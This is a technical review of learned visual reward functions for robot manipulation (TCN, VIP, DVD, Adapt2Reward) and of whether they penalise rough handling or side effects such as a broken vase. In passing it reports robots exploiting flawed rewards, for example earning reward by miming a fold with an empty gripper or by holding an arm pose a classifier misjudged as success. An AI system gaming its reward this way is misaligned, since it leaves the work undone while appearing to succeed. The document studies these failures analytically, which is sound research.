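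Another weakness is that TCN's reward captures pace only by comparing the robot's frame with the demonstration's frame at the same time step. A single image is a poor guide to speed. In tests by Dwibedi and colleagues, the one-frame network had a 30.2% error rate on questions about motion, such as whether a hand was reaching for the container, compared with 18.3% for the 13-frame version. If a robot is in the right position whenever the camera takes a picture but shakes in between, most of the shaking won't affect TCN's reward. Neither will a grip that is too tight, unless the object visibly deforms.

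Third, the robot may copy the broad movement and miss what matters about the object. Sieb, Xian and colleagues (2019), in *Graph-Structured Visual Imitation*, tested the TCN reward on a Baxter robot as a comparison for their own method. In the pouring task, the robot moved the can along the demonstrated path but never tilted it correctly to pour. In a block-stacking task, the TCN cost over time did not distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones. The robot still stacked a block that was already in its gripper in three of five runs, so it could produce a smooth trajectory.

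This was a hard test for TCN, because each network had only 10 training videos plus the demonstration, far less than the original hour of video. Sieb and colleagues chose that number so that collecting data would take the same time for both methods. The pattern still agrees with what Huey and colleagues saw with a standard image network, where robots that failed had often followed the general motion but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. Huey and colleagues suspect that distances between frames depend more on the arm than on such details.

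### A vase that was not in the demonstration

If a vase stands on the robot's table in the middle of the straight path, the robot has a good chance of avoiding it if the demonstrator had the same vase in the same place and moved the cup around it. The detour is part of the demonstrated path, so the reward favors it. But the robot has only learned to follow that path, so if someone moves the vase 20 centimeters to the side, the robot may run straight into it.

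If there was no vase in the demonstration, the situation is worse, because the careful person went straight through the place where the vase now stands. Suppose the robot keeps pace with the person but swings out around the vase, so that its cup is 10, 15 and 10 centimeters off the demonstrated line at the second, third and fourth seconds. In the terms of the earlier example, the detour costs 425. Going straight costs nothing, apart from whatever the fallen vase adds to the distance between the frames. If the vase falls just after the third second, nine scored frames are left. The fallen vase would have to add about 47 to the penalty in each of them before the detour became the better choice, as much as if the cup were 7 centimeters out of place until the end of the video. (This assumes that the two kinds of mismatch simply add up.)

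The vase probably would not count for so much, because TCN training gives the network no reason to represent objects that stay still. Even if the network did represent the vase, the reward might not penalize its fall. The demonstration shows a table without a vase, so an upright vase is already a mismatch in every rollout. If the robot knocks it off the table and out of the camera's view, the scene looks more like the demonstration than before, and the reward could go up. Nobody seems to have tested this with TCN, but it follows from comparing each frame with a scene that never contained a vase.

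One possible fix is to compare objects instead of whole images. Sieb and colleagues did this by detecting individual objects and rewarding the robot for matching their relative positions in the demonstration. Their method outperformed TCN on their robot, but its reward only includes objects that appear in both the demonstration and the robot's scene. An extra vase in the robot's scene would therefore not affect the reward, whether it was intact or broken. In their stacking test, the measured mismatch with the demonstration was zero for a correct attempt on either a cluttered or a tidy table. Sieb and colleagues rightly counted this as robustness to clutter, but a robot that has to avoid side effects needs a reward that accounts for clutter such as the vase.

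### What later methods changed

Zakka and colleagues called TCN's use of matching times "a constraining limitation" for tasks that have to run at different speeds. In their simulated sweeping task, a gripper took more than twice as long as a long stick that could push everything at once, so it made little sense for either to match the other's timing. The team trained an embedding to find corresponding moments in different videos of the same task, then rewarded closeness to the average final frame. This lets robots with different bodies learn from the same videos, but it removes the reward for keeping a careful pace. In one example, an arm that collided with a drawer instead of opening it still earned partial reward for moving towards it.

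ORCA, a reward developed by Huey and colleagues, keeps the order of the demonstration but drops its timing. It estimates the probability that the robot has passed through all the demonstrated frames in sequence, at any speed. A robot that follows it should still take something like the demonstrated path, but the reward does not encourage it to move slowly.

Other researchers replaced the learned embedding with explicit measurements of objects. *6D Object Pose Tracking in Internet Videos for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) traces this shift in its review of earlier work. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) extracts the movement of the hand and the handled object from one human video, along with the target object if the task involves two. Such measurements can capture a cup's tilt much more precisely than TCN's 32-number embedding, but they don't include a vase that is neither the handled object nor the target.

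*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses a single demonstration, but as a scale for measuring progress, "not a trajectory to imitate frame by frame". Its network compares the robot's last five frames with every part of the demonstration. The robot earns reward only when the best match has high confidence and is further along in the demonstration than any previous best match. The method was tested on folding clothes, a far longer task than pouring beads. With this reward and 90 practice attempts, a two-armed robot improved from 2 successes in 30 attempts to 25 in 30.

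The confidence check might encourage care, because the robot would stop earning reward after an accident that made the scene unrecognizable. But the reward function has no penalties, so if the later frames still match confidently after the vase falls, the fall doesn't reduce the robot's total reward.

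## Value-implicit pretraining: distance to a picture of the goal

VIP (2022) rewards the robot for getting closer to a goal image and needs no demonstration to follow. Its network learned from human video to estimate the distance between two images, which is roughly the number of frames of ordinary activity between them. A goal image shows the whole table, not just the cup, so it might protect the vase even if no one mentions it. How much protection it gives depends on what the distance measures and how the rewards add up over a rollout.

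### Turning video into a distance

Ma and colleagues treat every clip as a record of someone trying to bring about its last frame. In a clip of a person carrying a cup to a coaster, the goal is the frame with the cup on the coaster. The reward r(o, g) for a frame o and a goal frame g is −1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so every frame before the goal gets −1.

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total reward still to come. Each frame before the goal has a reward of −1, so a frame 20 frames before the goal would have a value of −20 if all rewards counted equally. VIP instead discounts later rewards, multiplying each by one more factor of γ = 0.98 than the one before. The value is then −(1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁹), or about −16.6. It never falls below −50, however far away the goal is.

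Training cuts random stretches from the clips and treats the last frame of each stretch as a goal. The clips contain about 4.3 million frames, so there are very many possible goals.

The next step would be to find the best way for the person to move. Ma and colleagues write this as a search for the behavior that maximizes total reward minus a penalty, which grows as the behavior departs from what people in the videos did. Nobody can solve this problem directly, because the videos don't record the people's movements as commands.

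The way around this is to solve a different problem with the same answer, which mathematicians call the dual problem. A road map gives the flavor of it. One can search for the shortest route to a town, or one can write on every junction its distance from the town. Anyone who has the distances can read off the route. In the dual of the video problem, the unknown is the value of each frame, not the movement to make in it. Ma and colleagues assume that the same movement in the same situation always has the same result. The next frame of the video then already shows what the unrecorded movement did, and the movements drop out of the formula. For a given goal g, the task is to choose values V that minimize

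(1 − γ) E[V(o₀)] + log E[exp(r(o, g) + γV(o′) − V(o))]

where o₀ is a first frame, o and o′ are consecutive frames, and E means the average over the data. The expression inside exp( ) is zero when the value of a frame equals its own cost plus the discounted value of the next frame.

The final step explains the word "implicit" in the method's name. Ma and colleagues don't train a separate network to output values. They let distance in the embedding stand for the value, so that V(o) = −d(o), where d(o) = ‖f(o) − f(g)‖ is the distance between the embeddings of the frame and the goal. After some algebra and one approximation, training adjusts the network to make this loss small:

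L = (1 − γ) E[d(o₀)] + log E[exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o))]

The first term pulls the first frame towards the goal. The second term grows when the distance doesn't shrink from one frame to the next. If d(o) is 8, the exponent is 0.35 when d(o′) is 7.5 and −0.14 when d(o′) is 7, so the loss is lower in the second case. Together, the two terms favor a distance that falls steadily over the clip.

(The main text of the VIP paper prints this loss with different signs in the exponent. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, noticed that the printed formula disagrees with the paper's pseudocode and released code, which match the version here.)

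Liu and colleagues also proved that the loss has no lower bound, because a network can keep reducing it by stretching all the distances. In their experiments, networks that learned something useful produced distances that were roughly the right frame counts multiplied by an arbitrary constant, so a distance of 10 does not correspond to a fixed number of frames.

Once training ends, the network stays fixed, and the reward for a step from image oₜ to image oₜ₊₁ is the decrease in distance:

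R(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) = d(oₜ) − d(oₜ₊₁)

The robot gains reward for getting closer to the goal image and loses it for moving away. This reward omits the original problem's penalty for departing from human behavior, which was the part most likely to carry over people's habits, so a robot can approach the goal image in a way no person would and still receive the full reward.

### Experiments scored by completion

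Ma and colleagues tested VIP on 12 tasks in the FrankaKitchen simulator, each filmed from three camera positions, for 36 combinations. Before each action, a planner proposed 32 candidate sequences of 12 movements, tried them in the simulator and scored them with VIP's reward. The planner succeeded about 30% of the time, and average success rose to 44% when it had more candidates to choose from. VIP was the only reward they tested that led to more than trivial progress when the arm started away from the object.

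They then tried four tasks on a real arm, with about 20 demonstrations for each except the drawer task, which had 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts. The robot learned to copy the recorded movements without practicing, giving more weight to those that VIP rewarded highly. The table compares its success rate over 10 rollouts with that of a robot that used the same embedding but weighted every recorded movement equally.

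| Task | What counted as success | Weighted by VIP's reward | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | The drawer is far enough in for its spring to load | 100% | 50% |
| Push a bottle | The bottle is level with a goal line | 90% | 50% |
| Place a toy watermelon | The toy is fully on the plate | 60% | 10% |
| Fold a towel | The top half cleanly covers the bottom half | 90% | 20% |

These were impressive results for a reward learned only from videos of people. But the success criteria cover only whether the task was completed, so a robot could slam the drawer or knock something over with the bottle and still succeed. The weighting also slightly favors haste, because a recorded movement gets a larger weight if it covers more distance in one step.

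Ma and colleagues also tried training VIP's network on the task recordings alone, without Ego4D. Robots that used this network never succeeded, and a hardware safety check almost always stopped them to prevent damage to the robot. The check was separate from the reward, which shows that the researchers didn't rely on the reward to prevent dangerous movements. The check isn't evidence that VIP's reward discourages them.

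In 8 of the 12 simulated tasks, VIP's rewards correlated strongly with the simulator's hand-written reward from at least one camera position. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that VIP captures a human notion of progress, and it probably is. But it isn't evidence of care, because the hand-written reward has no term for damage. Even a reward that matched it perfectly would not penalize breaking the vase.

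### Only the first and last pictures count

VIP's reward has a simple property that settles much of the question about manner. Let d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on be the distances to the goal image over a rollout that ends at d_T. The total reward is

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_T₋₁ − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

Every distance except the first and last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels, making this a telescoping sum. Ma and colleagues point out that in their planner, which doesn't discount, a candidate's score therefore depends only on the distance at its last image.

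If the distances in a rollout are 10, 6, 9, 3 and 0, the rewards are 4, −3, 6 and 3, which add up to 10. The distance rises from 6 to 9 because the arm clips the vase, which rocks and then settles. The robot loses 3 points when the vase rocks and gets them back when it settles, so a rollout that never touched the vase would also earn 10.

This is sometimes desirable. A robot that spills coffee and wipes it up should regain the reward it lost, and with VIP it does, as long as the table looks the same afterwards. It also can't gain extra reward by knocking the vase over and standing it up again, which a less carefully designed reward function might allow.

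Without discounting, two rollouts with the same first and last images earn the same total reward, however roughly the robot moved in between. A near miss doesn't lower the total, and neither does a hard grip that leaves no visible mark. A spill or a broken vase can affect the total only to the extent that it changes the network's embedding of the last image.

### The vase in the goal image

The best argument for VIP is that its reward may penalize damage without anyone having to write a penalty for it. Suppose the user's goal photograph shows the cup on the coaster and the vase upright beside it. If the vase lies in pieces at the end of the rollout, the final camera view differs from the photograph, and its distance from the goal may stay above zero. The reward would then penalize breaking the vase. The same photograph could also protect the lamp, the tablecloth and whatever else is in view,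 whereas the designer of a hand-written reward has to think of each object in advance.

The protection covers only what the photograph shows. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposal for testing household robots, notes that a goal image may be underspecified, for instance when some objects are out of view. Water that runs off the back of the table is also out of view, and so is a vase that the arm hides from the camera at the end. If the user took the photograph before putting the vase on the table, VIP has the same problem as TCN, and pushing the vase out of the camera's view could increase the reward.

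Using several goal images may not help. In the real-robot tests, Ma and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the last frame from every demonstration. If the vase stood somewhere different each time, the average might not correspond to any one position, and the penalty for moving the vase could be weak.

The network also may not represent the vase at all. As with TCN, training does little to encourage it to represent something that stays still. For each clip, Ma and colleagues added a few frames from unrelated videos, and the loss is lower if the network places those frames far from the goal. This gives the network some encouragement to represent the surroundings, but two unrelated kitchens differ in so many ways that it can easily tell them apart without representing a vase.

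### How much a broken vase would have to cost

Even a visible breakage changes what the robot does only if it raises the final distance enough. In an invented example, a careful route takes 20 steps and a hasty one takes 8. Both start at a distance of 10, make even progress and end at 0, so the careful robot earns 0.5 per step and the hasty one 1.25. Without discounting, both earn 10 in total. If the hasty robot breaks the vase and the final distance rises at all, the careful route earns more.

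Most robot learning does discount later rewards, however. With the factor of 0.98 that VIP uses in training, the totals are different:

| Route | Final distance | Total without discounting | Total with a discount of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 20 steps | 0 | 10 | 8.31 |
| Hasty, 8 steps, vase intact | 0 | 10 | 9.33 |
| Hasty, 8 steps, vase broken | 0.4 | 9.6 | 8.95 |

The hasty robot now earns more than the careful one even after breaking the vase. For the careful route to be the better choice, the breakage would have to add about 1.09 to the final distance, more than a tenth of the total distance. This assumes that the lost progress is spread evenly over the eight steps. If it all came at the moment of impact, the figure would be between about 1.02 and 1.17, depending on when the vase broke.

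The preference for haste comes from the discount. Discounting VIP's reward by a factor of 0.98 per step amounts to subtracting 2% of the remaining distance after each step. The careful robot spends longer away from the goal, so it loses about 1.69 in total, while the hasty one loses 0.67. With a milder discount of 0.99, the breakage would only have to add about 0.57 to the distance for the careful robot to score higher.

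A planner that looks only a limited number of steps ahead can favor haste even without a discount. Ma and colleagues' planner compared the images it predicted after 12 steps. By then the hasty robot has finished, while the careful one is still at a distance of 4 from the goal. The planner would choose the careful route only if the broken vase added more than 4 to the hasty robot's distance.

A breakage could add that much if VIP's idea of distance is taken literally. The distance is supposed to reflect the number of steps still needed to reach the goal image, and no number of steps will turn shards back into a vase. The penalty for each step would continue forever and, with a discount of 0.98, add up to 50, the largest distance possible. The hasty robot's undiscounted total would then be −40. This would protect the vase, but it would be a crude kind of care, because a harmless permanent stain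 would be penalized just as heavily.

The trained network is unlikely to reproduce this, because the footage contains few breakages and because the distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry assumes a reversible world, in which getting from the goal back to the start is as easy as getting from the start to the goal. They did not see it hurt performance, but their tasks involved drawers and towels, which a robot can reopen and unfold. Breaking a vase may take five frames, which corresponds to a distance of about 4.8. A symmetric distance would then also put the intact vase only 4.8 from the broken one, although the robot cannot undo the break.

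Still, 4.8 is more than both 1.09 and 4, so symmetry alone doesn't defeat the case for VIP. The more serious doubt is whether a vase at the edge of the picture changes the embedding by anything like that amount, which Ma and colleagues did not test. They did find that on videos of successful robot demonstrations, the distance to the last frame rose at 24% of steps, when ideally it would always fall. That was the best result among the networks they compared, but with so many small rises in successful work, a modest one caused by the vase might not stand out.

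### Slow handling as distance

VIP learns from the timing of human video, so in a sense it picks up people's habit of slowing down with a full cup, but it learns that slowness as information about how far away the goal is.

If a person takes 20 frames to carry a full cup to the coaster and 8 frames to carry an empty one, the ideal distance from the start of the movement to the goal, with VIP's discount, is about 16.6 for the full cup and 7.5 for the empty one. A robot carrying the full cup can therefore earn 16.6 points in total, whatever its speed. The person's caution raises the total reward for the task but doesn't reward the robot for being careful. Rushing earns the same points sooner, so discounting later rewards favors rushing. If the cup is opaque and the network can't detect whether it is full, it will probably assign both cases the same starting distance, somewhere between the two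 values.

This follows from using time as the measure of progress. In their survey and benchmark, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe that labels based on time equate achievement with elapsed time. They note that when a method counts the seconds or steps remaining, a slow but correct attempt has more time to go than a fast one in the same state. They class VIP separately, as a distance to a goal in an embedding, but its training has the same effect.

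Liang and colleagues also point out that this kind of distance can treat a useful step backwards as lost progress, such as when a robot pulls back to get a better grip. Over a whole rollout, the robot regains the lost VIP reward once it moves forward again. But a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may not account for that recovery, and may carry on with a cup that is slipping.

People's slowness could help in one way. If people move slowly whenever their hands are near a vase, pictures of a hand near a vase will tend to come many frames before the goal, and VIP may place them further from it. A short-sighted planner would then have some reason to steer around the vase, because VIP would place the images along the wider path closer to the goal. This is speculative because it requires the network to connect slowness with the vase, and it would work only where people visibly slow down.

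### Rewarding predicted motion instead

The most direct criticism of VIP's use of time comes from Verghese and Atkeson in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*. People in everyday videos hesitate, get distracted and stop one task to do another. If someone carrying a cup pauses for 30 frames to answer a question, every frame before the pause is 30 frames further from the goal, though nothing about the task has changed. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) describes a similar problem in robot demonstrations, where hesitations and repeated attempts make estimates of progress inaccurate.

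When the aim is to learn care, this criticism applies to only some pauses. A pause to answer a question is noise, but a careful robot should learn to pause until the coffee stops sloshing. Both pauses have the same effect in VIP's training.

Verghese and Atkeson's alternative rewards the robot for moving objects the way people move them. They collect Ego4D and EPIC-Kitchens videos of one task, such as opening a microwave, and use existing software to outline the objects that matter to the task and track points on them. A network then learns to predict where each point will go in the next frame. When the robot tries the task, the reward compares the predicted movement of each point with its actual movement. If the two movements are the vectors p and q, the point scores

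max(p · q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖), 0)

A point's score is 1 if it moves in the predicted direction, 0.5 if it is off by 60 degrees, and 0 if it moves sideways or backwards. The reward for the step combines these scores into a number between 0 and 1.

They compared their reward with VIP's on a real arm that had first learned each task from 10 demonstrations. The arm then practiced for 100 attempts with one of the two rewards, which took an hour to an hour and a half. Each percentage after practice comes from three training runs with 20 test attempts each.

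| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe coffee grounds off a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Practicing with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one failed attempt, the robot missed the microwave's handle and pulled back anyway, and VIP still gave it some reward. In one cloth-folding run, the robot learned to skip the first corner and move its empty gripper straight to where the fold should end. The goal image showed the gripper there, above the folded cloth, and the distance evidently depended more on the gripper than on the cloth. Liu and colleagues saw the same weakness in simulation, where VIP's score wrongly indicated progress when a robot mimed opening a window without touching the handle.

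The comparison is somewhat unfair to VIP, which is a single network for any task with a goal image, while Verghese and Atkeson trained a new network for each task. It also doesn't contradict the real-robot results from 2022. In those tests the robot only copied recorded movements, so it had little opportunity to discover that an empty gripper in the right place would score well. In the simulated cabinet task, where the robot had far more practice, the two rewards performed about equally. Still, if VIP's distance can fail to register whether the cloth is folded, when folding it is the whole task, there is little reason to expect it to register a vase that has nothing to do with the task.

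The motion-based reward could do better with the object being handled. If a cup tips over when the network predicts that it will glide sideways, the points on the cup move in the wrong direction and the robot loses reward. These rewards also don't telescope, so the robot doesn't later regain the reward it lost for a bad movement in the middle of a rollout.

It captures less about how a movement is done, because the formula compares only the directions of movements and ignores their lengths. A cup that travels at twice the predicted speed scores just as well at each step. Verghese and Atkeson also found that the robot delayed finishing to keep collecting points, and they fixed this by subtracting 1 from every reward. Each step now gives a negative reward unless the match is perfect. If the match is 0.8 throughout, a 20-step carry totals −4 and an 8-step carry −1.6, so the faster carry again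 scores higher.

The method does worst on harm to bystanders because its reward counts only points on objects that matter to the task. A vase near the cup isn't one of those objects, so knocking it over doesn't change the reward unless the vase gets in the way of the cup. VIP's reward might at least reflect that a vase is missing from the final image.

Verghese and Atkeson tried a version in simulation that tracked every point in the scene. Its reward was noisier, and the robot learned more slowly. Even that version would probably not protect the vase, because a point that moves in an unexpected direction scores 0 rather than a negative number. A vase that should stand still has no predicted direction to match, so knocking it over would barely reduce the reward.

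On the real arm, protection against damage came from outside the reward, as in the VIP experiments. Verghese and Atkeson used an impedance controller, which makes an arm give way somewhat like a spring when it meets resistance. The controller ran about 1,000 times a second, and they credit it with preventing the robot from damaging itself or its surroundings.

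## Domain-agnostic video discriminators: do two videos show the same task?

DVD (2021) takes two whole videos and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to show the same task. "Domain-agnostic" means one video can show a person and the other a robot. The user films a person doing the task once, and the robot's reward is the score DVD gives when it compares the robot's video with that film.

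A video shows much more about how a task is done than VIP's goal image does. *Vid2Robot* (2024) gives the example of holding a flag versus waving it, which can end in the same picture. DVD could therefore distinguish a smooth carry from a jerky one even if both leave the cup on the coaster. Whether it does depends on which videos count as showing the same task during training.

### Training on three videos at a time

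DVD's training resembles TCN's, but with whole videos in place of single frames and task categories in place of timing. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick a video, for instance of a person closing a drawer.
2. Pick another video from the same category, which may show a robot arm closing a different drawer.
3. Pick a third video from another category, such as pushing something from left to right.
4. Score the first video against each of the other two, and adjust the network to bring the matching pair's score closer to 1 and the other pair's closer to 0.

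If s(a, b) is the score for videos a and b, training minimizes

L = −E[log s(first, match) + log(1 − s(first, other))]

where E is again the average over the data. With scores of 0.8 for the matching pair and 0.3 for the other, the loss is about 0.58. Scores of 0.95 and 0.1 reduce it to about 0.16. (The DVD paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which makes it a quantity to maximize.)

Only the part of the network that compares videos is trained this way. A fixed encoder, pretrained on Something-Something, turns each video into an embedding, and a smaller network learns to compare the embeddings. Only this smaller network is trained from scratch, although the Stanford AI Lab blog post *Reward Isn't Free* describes the classifier that way.

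DVD needs task categories and robot demonstrations, which Chen and colleagues list as limitations, though as few as 20 demonstrations per task can be enough.

### Choosing between imagined futures

To choose the robot's movements using the score, Chen and colleagues used a second network that predicts what the camera will show if the robot makes a given sequence of movements. In simulation, the planner proposed 100 random sequences of 20 steps each. The second network predicted a video for each, DVD scored each video against the human demonstration, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence. The whole process ran three times, for 60 steps in all.

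This procedure creates two obstacles to care, regardless of how the videos are labeled. DVD can penalize a falling vase only if the fall appears in the predicted video. The simulated camera produced images of 180 by 120 pixels, and a prediction network trained on few examples of falling vases may show the vase standing or blur it into the background. The reward would then be based on a video that omits the accident.

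The other obstacle is that the method probably rewards haste, as with VIP's short-sighted planner. The human video shows a complete task, but each imagined video covers only 20 of the 60 steps in the robot's attempt, so a drawer slammed shut in that time probably matches the demonstration better than one still closing gently. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Scoring all 60 steps together, as a later system did, would remove it.

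### What human video added in 2021

The main experiments took place in a simulator with a robot arm, a drawer, a faucet, a cup and a coffee machine. Chen and colleagues changed the colors, the camera angle and the arrangement of objects to create new environments. Training DVD on human and robot videos, rather than robot videos alone, raised the robot's success rate in these environments by roughly 20 percentage points.

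They also tested DVD on tasks for which it had no robot demonstrations. Success rose from 33% with robot video alone to 55% with the best mixture of robot and human video. On a real robot arm, DVD succeeded in 13 or 14 of 20 attempts, depending on the setup. In 2021 this was good evidence that human video could help a reward function generalize beyond the laboratory where the robot data came from.

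The success criteria measured only the target object. A drawer that started open at 0.07 in the simulator's units counted as closed if it was below 0.05 in the last frame. The faucet counted as turned if its handle moved by more than 0.01. An attempt that knocked the cup off the table while closing the drawer would still have counted as a success.

### The robot that kept pushing the cup

Something close to that happened with *Concept2Robot* (Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2020), which Chen and colleagues included for comparison. It used a video classifier directly as a reward. The classifier had learned to label human actions, and the robot received a higher reward when its video looked more like the requested action. In simulation, the robot learned to perform a large share of 78 manipulation tasks.

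In the DVD experiments, the classifier chose among all 174 Something-Something categories and was trained without robot videos. The robot it guided often pushed the cup regardless of the task researchers had asked for. This raised its success rate on the cup-pushing task and made it look better at following instructions than it was.

On the other tasks, the same push was a side effect that nobody counted. An attempt at the drawer task succeeded if the robot closed the drawer and failed if it didn't, whether or not it also pushed the cup. The success rate for that task therefore doesn't show whether the robot pushed the cup. Pushing an empty simulated cup is harmless, but the results would look the same if the cup had been full of coffee.

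It isn't clear why the classifier rewarded this behavior. This may be because its categories use the word "something" for every object, so the reward depends on whether the robot seems to be doing the right general kind of action. Pushing a cup is at least visible activity, and the classifier had no examples of robots failing to close drawers.

### Gentle and rough videos under one label

DVD learned from robot videos too, so it had a better chance of recognizing what the arm was doing. But its training creates a more basic problem for care, because it pushes gentle and rough versions of the same task towards the same score. Suppose one person in the "closing something" category eases a drawer shut and another slams it so hard that a glass on top falls over. Both clips have the same label, so when either is paired with a third closing video, the correct answer is 1, and any lower score increases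 the loss.

DVD has to match videos of people and robots doing the same task at different speeds and in different rooms, and training rewards it for ignoring those differences. If the user replaces a careless demonstration with a careful one, the reward should hardly change. TCN is almost the reverse, because it rewards the robot for keeping the demonstrator's pace.

The argument has a limit, which a little arithmetic makes clear. Take a fixed demonstration of someone pushing a cup. If a certain kind of clip makes up a share p of the matching videos and a share q of the non-matching ones, the score that minimizes the loss is

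s = p / (p + q)

In an invented example, gentle pushes make up 40% of the matching videos and 1% of the others, while rough pushes make up 10% and 1%. The ideal score is then 0.98 for a gentle push and 0.91 for a rough one, even though both have the same label.

But the difference comes from how common each kind is. If most people in the videos shoved the cup, the rough push would score higher. Because people are usually competent, the scores could still weakly favor ordinary, careful handling, and a planner that picks the highest score might act on that preference. The scores could just as easily penalize a robot that is unusually careful, for the same reason that TCN does. The difference of 0.07 is also so small that errors in the imagined videos could outweigh it.

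The glass on top of the drawer is harder still, because a clip's category covers only one of the things that happen in it. If someone closes a drawer and a glass falls, "closing something" is still an accurate label. The comparison network would learn to ignore the glass if the data included many such clips, and it may never learn how to treat a falling glass if there were only a few.

### What the network may still contain

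A network trained to give two kinds of video the same label may still represent the difference between them. Liu and Doughty (2026) tested this on Something-Something in *Let's Split Up*. They merged related categories into 54 broader ones. One of these combined bending something until it breaks, bending it so that it deforms, and trying to bend something that won't bend. They then trained two classifiers, each with half of the broad categories merged and the other half left as the original categories.

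Liu and Doughty aimed to recover the merged distinctions without new videos. This kind of classifier has a list of numbers, called weights, for each category. To find the weights for "so that it falls over", they took the weights for poking something so that it falls over and subtracted the average weights of all the poking categories. Adding the result to the weights for pushing estimates the weights for a category the classifier never had, pushing something so that it falls over. A refined version also handled descriptions that no existing category contained.

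The two edited classifiers identified the finer categories with 46.3% and 38.4% accuracy, compared with 27.6% and 30.7% for CLIP, on which LIV is based. With one labeled clip for each finer category, accuracy on the first half rose to 52.8%. Training only the new weights on all the labeled clips raised it to 86.7%, but the classifier then got most of the other categories wrong. The rest of the network had stayed fixed, so it must still have contained much of the information that the merged labels left out.

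These results qualify the claim that shared labels erase differences in care, because the labels may erase them only from the final score. DVD's fixed encoder may well produce different embeddings for a smooth close and a slam. But the robot's optimizer uses only the score, so it has no access to that difference unless someone adds labels that draw on it.

It is also unclear how well this would work for damage. Liu and Doughty found that differences in direction were the easiest to recover, and that differences in the number of objects, how objects interact and whether an action succeeded were the hardest. A cup knocking into a vase is an interaction between objects, so it may be one of the harder cases. More encouragingly, they recovered some distinctions about breaking that the training labels had not required.

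### When gentleness is the task

The obvious remedy is to make the distinction part of the label. Two of DVD's 15 training categories already do something like this. One is poking an object so lightly that it doesn't move or barely moves, and the other is pushing an object so that it moves slightly. A video of a hard shove belongs to neither category, so if it is paired with a video of a light poke, the pair is non-matching and training moves the pair's score towards 0.

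Giving rough pushes their own category removes them from the matching videos. Their p in the earlier formula becomes 0, and their ideal score drops from 0.91 under the shared label to 0. This requires no change to DVD's training method.

The Something-Something dataset groups similar actions. Goyal and colleagues showed workers each group together, which encouraged them to film several of its actions with the same object. A network then can't guess the category from the object and has to respond to what happened to the object.

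Early networks did this very poorly. In 2017 the best attempt at all 174 categories was wrong 88.5% of the time, though video models have improved a great deal since. In *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning*, Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues (2018) trained networks on the same videos with 50 broad groups, with the 174 categories and with full captions. Training on the finer tasks tended to produce features that worked better on new problems, so labels for care might also help with tasks other than judging care.

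DVD's gentle categories fall well short of teaching a robot to be careful, because they describe how far an object moves, which reveals little about force. The robot's version of one category is even less like gentleness. Chen and colleagues had the arm avoid moving any objects in those demonstrations, and the follow-up system Adapt2Reward describes the corresponding task as a very light poke. A network that learns from an arm that moves nothing may learn to recognize stillness, which helps little when the robot has to carry a cup.

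The network also sees few training examples that require fine distinctions. If every category is equally likely to supply the third video, only 1 of 14 examples that begin with a light poke includes a slight push. In the other 13, the network can usually rely on cruder differences, such as whether the object moves up or down. Drawing the non-matching video from a similar category more often would help.

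A larger difficulty is that care applies to every task, while each DVD category describes only one. Pushing gently, closing gently and pouring without a spill would each need their own videos. If each of 15 tasks could be done with or without a spill, with or without damage to a bystander, and gently or roughly, there would be 120 categories. Reusing one action's weights for another, as Liu and Doughty did, might avoid the need to film them all, but their accuracy was below 50%, which is too low to keep a robot from breaking a vase.

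DVD also gives a high score to whatever matches the user's video, even if the video shows a stack of boxes collapsing. Finer categories give users a way to ask for care, but a user who wants a drawer closed will probably just film a drawer closing, without thinking to show that the glass on top should survive.

### Adding the robot's failures

Some of DVD's weaknesses arise because its training videos all show tasks being completed. Robohub's *End to End Deep Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* illustrates the danger with a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier supplying the reward. The robot found an unusual arm position to which the classifier assigned a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The training examples of failure had included nothing like that position.

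Yang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Adapt2Reward* (ECCV, a computer vision conference, 2024) that a reward model learned from human video, such as DVD, can distinguish closing a drawer from opening one but may miss that the drawer is only half closed, or that the robot has accidentally opened it again. To address this, they added videos of robots failing.

Adapt2Reward uses a written instruction instead of a human demonstration, and its reward is the similarity between the instruction and the robot's video. A model trained only to score successes high and failures low could learn to reject anything unfamiliar, including successes in a new setting. Adapt2Reward therefore sorts each task's failed attempts into three clusters of similar videos. For each cluster, the model learns a "failure prompt", a short list of numbers attached to the instruction to represent that way of failing. Training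 raises the similarity between each failed video and the instruction with its cluster's failure prompt, and lowers the similarity between successful videos and the instruction with any failure prompt.

The researchers then repeated DVD's test in the same simulator, using four target tasks that none of the training videos showed. The model was trained on 560 robot videos for each of three other tasks, half of them failures, along with human videos from a varying number of categories. The table gives average success rates. Random movements succeeded 15% of the time.

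| Reward | Robot video only | With 3 human categories | With 6 | With 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 19.0% | 28.3% | 31.9% | 40.1% |
| LIV | 27.6% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 39.0% |
| Adapt2Reward | 29.9% | 44.7% | 69.3% | 67.0% |

DVD's figures are lower here than in 2021, but the target tasks and the planner were different. DVD and LIV also learned only from successful videos, so Adapt2Reward had more data as well as a different method. In separate tests with altered colors, camera angles and object positions, Adapt2Reward outperformed the best other reward by more than 28% on average. Yang and colleagues found that the model generalized less well without the failure videos, and that the failure prompts worked better than labeling each video a success or a failure.

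Every failure the paper describes is a failure to complete the task, and none involves damage. Some came from random movements, and others from attempts that nearly succeeded. The drawer failures fell into three clusters. In one, the arm mostly wandered over the table without touching it. In another, the robot closed the drawer and reopened it. In the third, it lined up with the drawer but did not finish closing it.

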